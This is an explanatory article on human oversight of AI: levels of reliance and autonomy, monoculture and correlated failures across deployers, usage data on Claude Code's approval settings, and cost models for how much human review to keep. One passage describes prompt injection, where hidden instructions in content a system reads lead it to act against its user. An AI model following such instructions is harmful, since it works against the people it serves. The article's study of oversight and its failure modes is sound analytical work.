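# Human oversight, reliance on AI systems and correlated failure

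## Reliance, oversight and failures that happen together

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that people review a system's outputs before they take effect, monitor the system as it runs and halt it when something goes wrong, or take over the cases it cannot handle. Organisations that adopt AI usually divide the work between people and the system. How each one divides it matters to others too, because many organisations get their AI from the same few companies. If a system they share breaks down, they all need people to step in at the same time.

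The largest failures happen only when organisations rely heavily on an AI system and many of them share the same one. If a single organisation uses a system and trusts it blindly, it mostly harms itself and the people it serves. A system shared by thousands of organisations does less damage if competent people check its work.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe the current concern in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review with more than 100 expert contributors. They write that a small number of AI models, most of them from the United States and China, now underpin applications in healthcare, finance, education and other fields that affect billions of people. A fault in one model can spread to every application that runs on it and so do harm in several sectors at once. Even models that different companies developed separately may share weaknesses, because they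 seem to process information in similar ways. Regulators struggle to track all the uses of a given model, and later repairs disrupt the work of those who depend on it.

AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision) may fail together if they share an underlying model, but Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence for this from systems in real use as limited. The previous edition of their report, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), found little research on how to predict such failures or limit the damage.

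### How much a deployer leaves to the system

A *deployer* is an organisation or person that uses an AI system in its own work, such as a hospital that reads scans with AI. The company that supplies the system is the provider. A deployer's *level of reliance* is the share and kind of decisions it lets the system make without a person checking them first. The kind matters as well as the share, so an insurer that lets AI settle nine in ten claims, all of them for cracked phone screens, arguably relies on it less than one that lets AI settle half of all claims, including disability claims.

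With a *human in the loop*, a person must approve each action before it happens. With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. The person in the loop is part of the decision, whereas the person on the loop has to notice that something is wrong and act in time. Finer scales of autonomy also exist. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) gives examples from critical infrastructure such as power and water networks. It would require a person's approval before a system reconfigures a network to restore service, because a mistake there can cause major harm, but it would let a system run predictive maintenance (working out which parts need attention before they break) with only supervision. At an insurer, a clerk who signs off each payment is in the loop. A supervisor who watches the day's total payouts on a screen, and can stop them,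 is on the loop, and the insurer's level of reliance is high even though someone is watching.

Some systems pass a difficult case, such as a claim with a missing medical report, to a person instead of deciding it, which is called *deferral*. The people who take over or answer questions when a system cannot proceed are its *human backup*. How well they work as a safeguard depends on the *catch rate*, the share of the system's errors that a reviewer notices and stops. *Automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny, lowers that rate.

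### How many deployers depend on the same system

A group of deployers is a *monoculture* if they all use the same system and a *polyculture* if they use different ones. The words come from farming, where planting a single crop species raises the risk of losing the entire harvest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), which examines three objections to making all decisions of one type with one algorithm, warns against judging the practice by a quick analogy with crops. The warning is fair because a hundred insurers that switch to one better system may make fewer mistakes in total, and the analogy can't show whether that gain outweighs the risk of failing together.

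Because markets are seldom pure monocultures, a useful term is *concentration*, the degree to which deployers depend on a few models or providers. If 60 insurers use one provider's model and 40 use another's, two faults, one in each model, are enough to stop all of them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) traces concentration to the cost of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that companies adapt to many uses. Only well-resourced firms can build the best ones, so many AI agents will probably run on a few similar models and inherit the same failure modes, security weaknesses and biases. Concentration can also be hard to see, because a hundred insurers could buy claims software from a hundred vendors and still depend on the same underlying model.

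*Correlated failures* occur together more often than they would if they were independent. Suppose two insurers' systems each fail on one day in a hundred. Independent failures would coincide about once in 10,000 days, or 27 years, so if the failures coincide every spring, something links them.

Independence is hard to establish, because systems with nothing in common can still fail on the same case. A claim form with contradictory dates, for example, will mislead most systems and most clerks. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether AI models agree too much depends on how much agreement one would expect from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares. A claim that failures are correlated therefore needs a stated baseline.

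Failures that happen together often have a *common cause*, meaning one fault, input, update or outage that makes several systems fail at once. On 13 November 2026, an outage of Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software, also disrupted the connector that lets Anthropic's AI system, Claude, work with users' mail and calendars. Claude also had two wider outages that day, which Anthropic did not attribute to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day*. Failures on the same day may have different causes. A common cause also need not be technical. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which looks at AI from an insurance perspective, gives the example of a single appeal-court ruling that widens liability for AI and so raises the expected losses of many otherwise independent firms.

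### A hundred insurers

In a hypothetical example, a hundred insurers each use AI to decide 1,000 claims a day, and the AI gets 1% of them wrong. A human review costs $5, and a wrong decision costs $150.

If nobody reviews anything, each insurer can expect ten wrong decisions a day, which together cost it $1,500. Reviewing all 1,000 claims would cost $5,000. Reviewing every claim would therefore cost more than it saves, even if reviewers caught every error, so each insurer has a good reason to rely heavily on the system.

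But 1% is an average. A system could make ten errors every day, or it could decide every claim correctly for 99 days and then, perhaps after a bad update, get every claim wrong on the hundredth. Most real systems presumably fall somewhere in between, but the extreme case shows the effect of sharing a system most clearly. The table below therefore assumes that every system has one such bad day in a hundred. Under low reliance, a person reviews every claim and, for simplicity, catches every error. Under high reliance, nobody reviews any claim. Where the insurers use different systems, the bad days fall independently of each other.

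| | Different systems | One shared system |
|---|---|---|
| **Low reliance** | On an average day one insurer's reviewers face 1,000 wrong recommendations and correct them. Reviewers elsewhere find nothing amiss. | For 99 days reviewers find nothing amiss. On one day the reviewers at all 100 insurers face 100,000 wrong recommendations between them. |
| **High reliance** | On an average day one insurer makes 1,000 wrong decisions, at a cost of $150,000. | For 99 days there are no wrong decisions. On one day there are 100,000, at a cost of $15 million. |

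Over a hundred days, the two high-reliance cells have the same average number of wrong decisions and the same average loss, but the timing differs. With different systems, about one insurer is in trouble on a typical day (sometimes none, sometimes two or three), and it can bring in temporary staff while the rest of the industry carries on. With a shared system, all hundred insurers are in trouble on the same day and try to hire from the same pool of claims handlers. Low reliance prevents the wrong decisions, but there is still a rush because reviewers who normally just confirm a recommendation have to decide 100,000 claims afresh. They are also poorly prepared for this, having had no errors to find in the previous 99 days.

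An insurer cannot tell from its own accounts which column of the table it is in. Each insurer has one bad day in a hundred and, if it relies heavily on the system, loses $150,000 on that day, whether or not the other 99 have their bad day at the same time. The usual way of testing AI has the same limitation. As *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) points out, standard evaluation checks whether a single deployment improves on a baseline, and a test of one deployment cannot show how its errors coincide with those of other deployments.

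*Resilience* is the ability of a group of deployers to keep working through a failure and to recover from it. If one of a hundred insurers fails, the other ninety-nine can lend it staff, but if all hundred fail together, none of them can help. Bengio and colleagues sort the measures that build resilience by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt afterwards. They count human-in-the-loop design among the measures for absorbing a shock, reasoning that people can maintain critical functions when AI systems fail. They also report that there is little concrete evidence on how well any of these measures work for AI. One reason for caution is that an insurer's reviewing staff may be large enough for ordinary days but far too small for a day when the whole industry needs reviewers.

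### Four ways a shared system can fail its users

Besides receiving a bad update, a shared system can stop working or give all its users the same wrong answers. One method of manipulation can work against it everywhere, and its provider can withdraw or change it.

An outage is the simplest case. The system produces nothing, everyone notices within minutes, and claims pile up until people decide them or the service returns. An insurer might keep a rival provider's product in reserve, but that product can be down too. *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down in confirmed outages* (Schoon, 2026) reported that the three products, which come from competing companies, were all down at the same time on 3 September 2026. The timing alone does not establish a common cause, but a deployer that used one of the three as its main system and another as its spare had neither.

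Wrong answers give no such signal. The system keeps running, and an insurer learns of the error only if somebody checks. If the shared model misread a new date format and treated valid policies as lapsed, all hundred insurers would refuse the same sort of claim. Asking a second AI system helps little if that system runs on the same model. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes how one unusual case can cause all the agents that share a model to make the same mistake at once, so that their agreement looks like a sign of reliability.

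Someone wrongly refused cover by one insurer would normally try another. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) observes that this protects people much less when the firms' errors are correlated, because the same person may be rejected everywhere. However, *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* expresses doubt that monoculture makes this kind of exclusion more likely.

People who manipulate a system look for its errors and repeat the ones that benefit them. A fraudster who finds wording that gets a false claim past one insurer's system can use it at all hundred insurers on the same afternoon. One method is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the system will read, such as a web page or a database entry, and the system follows them against its user's intentions. Bengio and colleagues consider these attacks particularly hard to defend against because the instructions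 arrive in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. A 1% error rate measured on honest claims is a poor guide to this kind of failure.

Finally, a provider can cut off access to a system that works perfectly. In August 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor, a tool for programmers, on 12 November. It gave about eleven weeks' notice, the longest the contract provided for. According to The Standard's *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (Grok Build is Cursor's new name), OpenAI extended access past the deadline and then signed a new agreement. Programmers who used OpenAI's models through the tool therefore kept them, but they had no say in either decision.

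Retiring an old model has a similar effect on a wider group. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that when a provider retires or abruptly withdraws a model, the risks of the many businesses that rely on it can shift at once. The replacement may well be better on average, but each of the hundred insurers will have learned over months which claims the old model tended to get wrong, and will have assigned its reviewers accordingly. They will all have to learn this again for the new model, starting on the same day.

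## Degrees of autonomy and what deployers choose

Human oversight of a system can range from approving every action to no supervision. Sheridan and Verplank divided this range into ten steps in 1978, and researchers still cite their scale widely. Shneiderman (2020) summarises and then criticises it in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. At step 1 the computer offers no help. It lists all the options at step 2, narrows them to a few at step 3, and recommends one at step 4. At step 5 it carries out its recommendation if a person approves, and at step 6 it does so unless a person vetoes it within a set time. At step 7 it acts and always reports afterwards. At step 8 it reports only if asked, at step 9 only if it decides to, and at step 10 it acts without regard to people.

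Up to step 5, a human is in the loop. Moving to step 6 changes what happens when reviewers can't keep up. Suppose an insurer's system decides 1,000 claims a day and the staff have time to review 200. At step 5 the other 800 customers wait, while at step 6 the decisions on their claims take effect unreviewed once the time for a veto runs out. On an ordinary day customers are better off with step 6. On a day when the system gets every claim wrong, step 6 leaves the insurer with 800 wrong decisions, whereas step 5 leaves it with a backlog.

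A single autonomy level for a whole system can also mislead, because a system may do some parts of a job alone and leave others to people. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits the work into gathering information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and gives each stage its own level. An insurer's software for water damage claims, for example, might have a high level of automation at every stage except the decision. It would collect the documents, estimate the loss and pay approved claims by itself, but a claims handler would decide which claims to approve.

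In this arrangement a person decides, but she relies on what the software has selected. If the software omits a clause that excludes frozen pipes, she will probably miss it. A handler at another insurer who reads the policy herself is much better placed to notice the clause, even though the deciding stage is no less automated. Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes what people do rather than merely replacing them.

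The scales describe how people and machines divide the work, but it is less clear that they predict how well the work will go. Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that models from human factors research have been of little use in predicting performance. An insurer can use the ten steps to describe its arrangement precisely, but not to predict how many more errors will occur at step 6 than at step 5.

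### Five roles for the person

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents a scale of autonomy for AI agents based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without the user's involvement. A developer can therefore give a simple agent high autonomy, or limit a very capable one to low autonomy by requiring it to consult its user before each action.

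| Level and role of the person | Who plans | Who acts | When the agent asks | How the person can stop or redirect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1. Operator** | The person | The person, with help from the agent on request | Before it carries out anything it has suggested | The person runs the work throughout and can stop using the agent |
| **2. Collaborator** | Both | Both, often in parallel | Frequently, as the work goes along | Edit the agent's work or take it over at any point |
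| **3. Consultant** | The agent, with comments from the person | Mostly the agent | When it needs expertise or a preference | Pause it and request changes, often without being able to take over |
| **4. Approver** | The agent | The agent | When it is stuck or about to do something consequential | Refuse approval, and set in advance which actions require it |
| **5. Observer** | The agent | The agent | Never | Switch it off entirely |

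Suppose a customer claims $8,000 for a floor ruined by a burst pipe. If the claims handler is the operator, she decides what to look into. She has the agent summarise the plumber's report, reads the policy herself and writes the decision. If she is a collaborator, she and the agent divide the tasks. The agent compares the repair quote with local prices while she phones the customer. When she sees that it has priced the wrong kind of flooring, she corrects the figure herself.

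As a consultant, she no longer works on the file. The agent draws up a plan, assesses the damage and asks her whether a pipe of that age could have leaked for months before it burst. As an approver, she hears nothing until the agent has settled on $7,200 and asks her to confirm the payment. As an observer, she can find the payment in a log the next day. If it looks wrong, her only control over the agent is the off switch, which also stops its work on every other claim.

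The consultant and the approver both answer questions, but the consultant is asked open questions, so she has to think about the pipe to answer them. The approver can confirm $7,200 without thinking about the claim. Feng and colleagues list meaningless "rubber stamping" among the unsolved problems of the approver role. They also doubt that an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to need approval. If an insurer relies on deferral, a claim that the agent wrongly treats as routine never reaches the approver.

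Feng and colleagues recommend the operator role for high-stakes work that requires expertise, and the approver role for large numbers of small decisions. They think the risks of the observer role usually outweigh its benefits, except possibly in closed environments, such as simulations, and in tasks where human intervention makes the result worse. They also point out that people learn a task by doing it, so an insurer that wants its human backup to stay in practice has a reason to prefer the operator and collaborator roles.

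Feng and colleagues suggest finding out which level an agent can manage by first running it on test tasks with nobody to help it. If it reaches a chosen success rate, they class it as level 5. If it fails, a helper approves or rejects its actions in the next round, answers its questions in the round after that, and so on until it passes. An insurer could run these tests on old claims whose correct outcome it knows.

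However, the test measures how much help an agent needs, which may differ from how much it seeks. An agent that never consults anyone and is often wrong would fail the first round and get a lower autonomy level, even if nobody can intervene when it is in use. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's argument that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability.

The paper also proposes that an outside body certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its tools and surroundings. The developer would have to renew the certificate if either changed, for example if a claims agent were given the power to issue payments.

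### Automation and control as two dimensions

All these scales have a single dimension. Shneiderman objects that this implies people must give up some control for every gain in automation, and makes full automation look like the goal. He treats automation and human control as separate dimensions, so a device can be high or low on each. A piano has little automation and leaves control to the player, which is why people enjoy it. An airbag is fully automatic and gives the driver no control because there is no time to react. A mousetrap has little of either. A modern camera automates a great deal, but its users still feel that they are operating it, and a surgical robot lets a surgeon make more precise cuts than she could by hand. For complex and poorly understood tasks, Shneiderman wants designers to aim for high levels of both automation and human control.

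He also warns against both excessive automation and excessive human control. His example of excessive automation is the flight-control software of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that had two fatal crashes. The software depended on a single sensor. Its designers were so sure of the software that the manual did not describe it and pilots were not trained to override it. As a remedy for excessive human control, he mentions devices that keep a car from starting when the driver has been drinking.

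Shneiderman finds the same one-dimensional thinking in the scale that the US Society of Automotive Engineers uses for cars, which runs from level 0 (no automation) to level 5 (the car drives itself in every situation). At level 4, the car handles all safety-critical driving, but only in certain areas and weather. An insurer could likewise limit its system to settling claims for cracked windscreens, excluding those for storm damage. A highly automated system can still have human backup. Some operators of driverless taxis, for example, keep staff who assist the cars remotely.

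The two-dimensional view shows differences that a single scale misses. Two insurers might both pay claims automatically and tell their staff afterwards, which puts both at step 7. At one, a manager can pause only storm claims, lower the payout limit and reopen all of the previous day's decisions at once, while the manager at the other can only switch the whole system on or off. The first manager has far more control with the same amount of automation, and will probably limit the damage from a bad update much sooner.

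For a single payment, though, the trade-off is real, because the payment either needs someone's approval before the money leaves or it doesn't. A one-line scale records this and roughly shows how much staff time each decision takes. An insurer that moves from step 5 to step 7 needs fewer handlers, however good its manager's controls are, so it has fewer people to call on when the system fails. Pausing the storm claims may take a few seconds, but staff still have to decide them.

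Shneiderman would presumably also reject the collaborator role, since he denies that computers are collaborators or teammates. But Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, accepts collaboration with AI as long as people keep the leading role and ultimate authority. Authority alone would be a weak condition, because an observer with an off switch also has it.

### The settings of one coding agent

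Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, illustrates some intermediate levels of autonomy. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the agent by default asks for approval before it runs a command or changes a file, so the user acts as an approver and has a great many requests to review. Users can avoid the prompts by confining the agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment in which its tools cannot do dangerous things. They can also turn off all prompts with a setting whose name begins with "dangerously" and which Anthropic calls unsafe in most situations. Auto mode, added later, replaces the user's approval with automated review.

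The sandbox limits what the agent can reach, while the other settings change who approves its actions. Feng and colleagues similarly separate autonomy from *agency*, which is lower when an agent has fewer tools. A deployer can therefore raise one and lower the other. An insurer might let its agent pay claims without supervision, but only from an account limited to $20,000 a day. If a bad update made the agent approve everything, the insurer would lose at most $20,000 before somebody had to look. The cap would not help customers whose claims the agent wrongly refused.

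Sandboxes also take work. Anthropic describes its own as safe but high-maintenance, since users have to configure each new capability. This may be one reason people who are tired of prompts turn them off rather than set up a sandbox.

### What users of that agent choose

The figures on how people use these settings come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses the company's own usage records. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users who had reached 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well. Users with around 10 sessions behind them interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in around 9%. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted.)

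Anthropic interprets the figures to mean that experienced users still supervise the agent, but instead of approving each action, they watch and step in when something goes wrong. They move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The figures fit this reading, but also others. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more correction, and that the default setting requires newcomers to approve actions until they change it.

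The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The approval data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published the results on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who disliked or distrusted the agent had presumably stopped using it long before that. Part of the rise from 20% to 40% may therefore reflect who stayed rather than users changing their minds.

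The interruption rate does not measure the share of an agent's mistakes that users catch, partly because users also interrupt for other reasons. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the users already had enough help to go on alone. The figures also leave out errors that nobody interrupted, so a user who steps in during 9% of turns might be catching nearly all of the agent's mistakes or very few.

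Anthropic also looked at nearly a million individual actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. Some human involvement was apparent in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks, but in only 67% on highly complex ones. Claude classified the actions and tended to overcount human involvement, so the true shares are probably lower. Anthropic suggests that involvement falls because approving each step becomes impractical when a task has many steps. That is plausible, but it means that people are less involved in complex tasks, where an insurer, for example, would most want an experienced claims handler.

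The agent partly compensates for this by stopping on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This form of deferral requires less of the user's attention than watching the agent does. Anthropic cautions that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

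Data on turn length support the claim that autonomy is partly a matter of choice. The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. They grew steadily, though one would expect jumps at each new model release if capability were the only cause. Anthropic concludes that its models could handle more autonomy than users give them.

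These findings all come from Anthropic's data on its own products. Anthropic concludes from them that rules requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making anyone safer. However, it sells the agent that such rules would slow down, and its study did not measure whether sessions with approval had fewer harmful errors than sessions without. Most of the detailed findings concern programming, where a user can run the code to see whether it works, but no similar test shows that an insurance claim was wrongly refused. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's work in law, medicine and finance may take considerable effort, and that users there may be slower to give agents more autonomy.

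### What other agents allow

Researchers outside the companies have less access to usage records, but they can compare what products permit. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) places 30 prominent agents on the five-role scale. It is based on public information up to the end of 2025 and correspondence with developers, and did not involve testing how the agents behave. The ratings are independent of the vendors, but Feng also helped to write the scale.

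Chat assistants mostly operate at levels 1 to 3, because they do one round of work and wait for the next message. Agents that operate a web browser reach levels 4 and 5, and some give users little chance to intervene before the task is finished. On the business platforms an insurer would probably use, the level changes between setup and service. It is 1 or 2 while an employee sets up the agent, choosing what triggers it and what it may do. Once in service, the agent often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email or a changed record can start it with nobody involved. The insurer's employee may therefore choose the level only once for all later claims, whereas a programmer can choose it for each session.

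The means of stopping an agent also vary. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found none for four that run autonomously, including business platforms from IBM and HubSpot. These agents may have an undocumented control, but a supervisor who has to look for it during a failure will lose time. On some business platforms, the only option is to stop all agents at once or withdraw the deployment. Supervisors there have little more than the off switch that Feng and colleagues require even at level 5.

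The index can't show how common high autonomy is among AI products, because it includes only agents that reach at least level 2. It also rates the most capable version that a user could readily set up, which may be more autonomous than the version most deployers run. Many deployers probably keep the default setting. HubSpot's platform, for example, requires approval for an agent's actions by default, though agents that start automatically can run without it. If a provider changed a default like this, reliance would change on the same day at every deployer that had kept it.

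## How a deployer can calculate what to leave to the system

A deployer can keep a product's default level of reliance or calculate a better one from what errors and reviews cost. The simplest calculation deals with one case at a time.

### One case

Suppose a system proposes to pay a claim. Let p be the probability that the proposal is right, L the loss if it is wrong, and c the cost of asking a person, who for now never makes mistakes. Letting the system decide costs (1 − p)L on average, and asking costs c. The system should therefore decide when

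(1 − p)L < c, or equivalently p > 1 − c/L.

This is Chow's rule, which C. K. Chow published in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that can reject an input instead of classifying it. For the insurer, a wrong decision costs $150 and a review costs $5, so the system should decide any claim on which its chance of error is below one in 30 (a confidence threshold of 96.7%).

The hundred insurers in the earlier example reviewed nothing, because an average error rate of 1% is well below the rate at which review is worth its cost. Applying the rule to each claim separately costs less. Suppose the system gets 0.2% of 900 simple claims wrong and 8.2% of 100 complicated ones, which still makes ten errors a day. Reviewing only the complicated claims costs $500 and leaves 1.8 errors, which cost $270. The total is $770, compared with $1,500 for no review and $5,000 for full review. But the insurer can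 only save this money if it knows which claims are complicated.

L and c depend on the task. Actions that nobody can undo, such as a financial trade, have a large L, and *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) calls for stricter controls on them. Work that is hard to check has a large c. Taken literally, Chow's rule favours leaving such work to the system, because asking a person is expensive. The paper instead calls for highly trusted systems or labour-intensive oversight. This advice seems safer, because a deployer that can't check the results doesn't know p.

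### Where the person is likely to err

Claims handlers make mistakes too. If a handler is right with probability q, asking her costs c + (1 − q)L, and the system should decide when

(q − p)L < c.

This can reverse the order in which a person should check claims. Suppose the system is right on 92% of storm claims and the handler on 94%. Asking her about a storm claim avoids an expected loss of $3 but costs $5. On claims with handwritten invoices, the system is right 95% of the time and the handler is always right, so asking her avoids an expected loss of $7.50. Chow's rule in its simple form would send her both kinds and put the storm claims first, because the system is less sure of those. If she had time for only one kind, she would check the storm claims and miss the handwritten invoices, where her review is worth more.

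*Learning to defer* makes this comparison part of the system's training. Madras and colleagues proposed it in 2018, and Mozannar and Sontag developed it in 2020. The training data record both a person's decision and the correct answer for each past case. The system uses both to learn how to decide cases and, at the same time, which ones to pass to a person. A small model can then specialize in the claims it will keep, and poor performance on the rest doesn't matter.

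The method needs many cases that people have decided and whose correct outcome is known. Few insurers will have enough of these for every kind of claim. The division of claims between handlers and the system is also based on how accurate the handlers were in those past cases. If experienced handlers leave, or if handlers become less careful once they mostly check the system's work, that division will be out of date.

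### The share of all cases

Both rules treat each case separately, but errors can spread. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) gives the example of a purchasing agent that misreads a supplier's page and places forty bad orders before anyone looks, where a clerk would have placed one.

They express this in a model of the cost per action. Let a be the share of actions that nobody reviews, c the cost of one review, h the expected harm of an unreviewed action, and b the strength with which errors spread. Then

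T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + ba).

The first term is the cost of the reviews. The second is the harm from unreviewed actions, and it includes the factor 1 + ba because an error does more damage when the actions that follow from it also go unreviewed. With b = 1.5, an unreviewed action does two and a half times as much harm when people review nothing as when they review nearly everything.

Raising a slightly saves c and adds h + 2bha in harm. The cost is lowest where the two are equal:

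a* = (c − h)/(2bh).

The formula holds if the result lies between 0 and 1. If c is at most h, the deployer should review everything, and if c is at least h(1 + 2b), it should review nothing.

For the insurer, c is $5 and h is 1% of $150, or $1.50. With b = 1.5, the best choice is to leave 78% of claims unreviewed.

| Share of claims unreviewed | Cost of reviews | Expected harm | Total per claim |
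|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $5.00 | $0.00 | $5.00 |
| 50% | $2.50 | $1.31 | $3.81 |
| 78% | $1.11 | $2.53 | $3.64 |
| 90% | $0.50 | $3.17 | $3.67 |
| 100% | $0.00 | $3.75 | $3.75 |

The total cost per claim stays within ten cents of the minimum if an insurer leaves anywhere from 57% to 99% of claims to the system. With 1,000 claims a day, it could nearly double its reviews, from 222 to 433, for about $100 a day, because avoided harm offsets most of the cost of the extra reviews. This would be a cheap way to keep experienced staff available in case the system fails.

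If errors don't spread, b is 0 and each unreviewed claim changes the cost by the same amount. The cheapest choice is then to review everything if h is above c, and nothing if h is below c.

A wrong estimate of h raises costs much more than a slightly wrong share does. If the true error rate is 2.7%, h is $4 and the best share to leave unreviewed falls from 78% to 8%. An insurer that kept leaving 78% unreviewed would pay $7.85 a claim, compared with $5 for reviewing everything. Darapaneni and colleagues also give 78% for an agent whose expected harm is "a third" of the review cost, but that figure requires a ratio of 0.3, and an actual third gives 67%.

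Darapaneni and colleagues call the model conceptual and acknowledge that nobody has estimated its parameters. They suggest that readers log an agent's actions for a week and estimate the parameters from the log. But an insurer can't estimate b from a week at a single level of reliance, because b describes how the harm changes with that level. The insurer would have to try at least two levels, and the higher one might be expensive.

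They also add two constraints. Some decisions need a person whatever the calculation shows, as European data protection law requires for some decisions with legal effects on someone, and a deployer can't review more than its staff can handle. The result is a separate share for each type of action. The calculation still covers only the deployer's own costs, so harm to customers or other firms counts only if the deployer has to pay for it.

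For the overall budget, the paper uses a result from information security. Gordon and Loeb found that the best level of spending never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss it protects against. But the paper's own model can exceed that limit. With h at $4, the best level of spending on reviews under the model is $4.58 a claim, or 46% of the $10 expected loss. A deployer should therefore not treat 37% as a ceiling for human review.

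### Steps and whole cases

Settling a claim usually takes several decisions, so a deployer may leave most decisions to a system but few claims entirely to it. Pal and Bhattacharya (2026), in *The Stochastic Gap*, measured this difference in a multinational company's purchasing records, which cover 251,734 purchases and about 1.6 million events. They worked out which steps an agent could take alone under a rule that passes a step to a person if the records hold fewer than 50 examples of the situation, a lot of money is involved, or what happened next varied too much in the past.

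With a fairly loose limit on that variation, the agent could take 72.2% of steps alone, but only 49.6% of purchases went from start to finish without a person. With a stricter limit, the shares were 53.3% and 7.1%. A single step that needs a person interrupts a purchase, and a few common steps occur in most purchases. An insurer that leaves half the steps in handling claims to a system may therefore still need a person on nearly every claim.

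Pal and Bhattacharya also assign an extra cost to each step passed to a person and a penalty to each mistake by the agent. They built a simulated agent from the earlier 80% of purchases and tested it on the rest. Under the strict limit, people stepped in 3.02 times per purchase, and 55.6% of purchases finished without a mistake by the agent. Under the loosest limit they report in detail, the figures were 1.90 times and 45.2%. If each intervention costs $5, the looser limit saves $5.60 per purchase, but about ten more purchases in a hundred include a mistake by the agent. The looser limit therefore saves money overall only if the mistakes in such a purchase cost less than about $54.

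A "mistake" here is any step that differs from what the company did next, and some of these steps may have been harmless or even better than the company's. The absolute figures are therefore a poor guide to how often a real agent would fail.

### When the risk changes over time

Using a single best share also assumes that the risk stays constant over time. In *When Should a Human Take Back Control?*, Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026) study agents whose errors come in clusters. In one of their recorded sessions, a coding agent looked for a script in the wrong place, even though an earlier search had shown where it was. Later it reported that some setup was missing after it had already inspected the file that contained it. A false belief like this can lead to more errors if it stays in the material the agent works from.

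They model this with a Hawkes process, a kind of formula that seismologists also use for aftershocks. Leaving out that they track two types of incident, which can set off each other, their simulation uses

incident rate = baseline + (1 − e) × (sum of the effects of past incidents).

The effect of each incident fades with time. The effort that goes into checking is e, which ranges from 0 to 1. Maximum effort stops old incidents from causing new ones, but incidents still occur at the baseline rate. While a person is in charge, she chooses e and how urgently to hand over to the agent. While the agent is in charge, e stays at a low automatic level, and she chooses how urgently to take over.

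Records of real agents give some support to the idea that incidents cluster. Yan and colleagues tested it on 78 coding sessions with 52 incidents, and on 9,017 decisions from a separate benchmark. In both datasets, models that used past incidents predicted later incidents better than models that ignored them. They describe the analysis as exploratory, and the labels for the coding incidents are provisional.

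The results on when to take over come entirely from simulation. Yan and colleagues trained a supervising program by trial and error to maximise a score that rises with a project's progress and quality and falls with staffing, checking, instability and handovers. The scores are negative, so those closer to zero are better.

| Supervision | Agent in charge at the start | Person in charge at the start |
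|---|---|---|
| Never switches | −98.1 | −96.0 |
| Switches, without a memory of when incidents occurred | −95.0 | −97.2 |
| Switches, with that memory | −93.6 | −94.7 |
| Approximate best, with full information | −93.3 | −94.2 |

With the memory, switching beat both fixed arrangements and came close to the benchmark. Without it, a supervisor that started with the person in charge did worse than one that never handed over, even though the first had a count of incidents. For an insurer, this suggests tightening review after a burst of errors and relaxing it after a period with few errors. An insurer with only a monthly error count could not do this.

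The amount of human work also varied widely. When the agent started in charge, a person was in control 0.9% of the time if past incidents had half their normal effect, 46.4% at the normal effect, and 73.6% at 1.5 times the normal effect. Raising the fixed cost of human control from 25% below normal to 25% above reduced the person's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. An insurer would struggle to plan its staffing from such a model without good measurements of this cost and the effect of past incidents.

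The simulation assumes that checking stops one error from leading to another and that the supervisor sees each incident as it happens. But an insurer may learn of a wrongly refused claim only when the customer complains weeks later. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that errors can accumulate during such delays, which may make steady supervision more valuable than stepping in afterwards. Their model also leaves out emergencies that require an immediate stop.

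### Starting from a quality target

Some deployers can't easily put a price on errors but do have a standard to meet. Azevedo (2026), in *Minimal Oversight*, works out how much review a given standard requires. Let s be the share of outputs that are right before review, k the catch rate and r the share that people review. The share that is right afterwards is s + (1 − s)kr, so reaching a target m requires

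r = (m − s)/((1 − s)k).

In Azevedo's example, the system is right 55% of the time, reviewers catch 65% of its errors, and the target accuracy is 80%. People then have to review at least 85% of the outputs. Even if they reviewed everything, accuracy would only reach 84%, so a target of 85% would require a better system or better reviewers.

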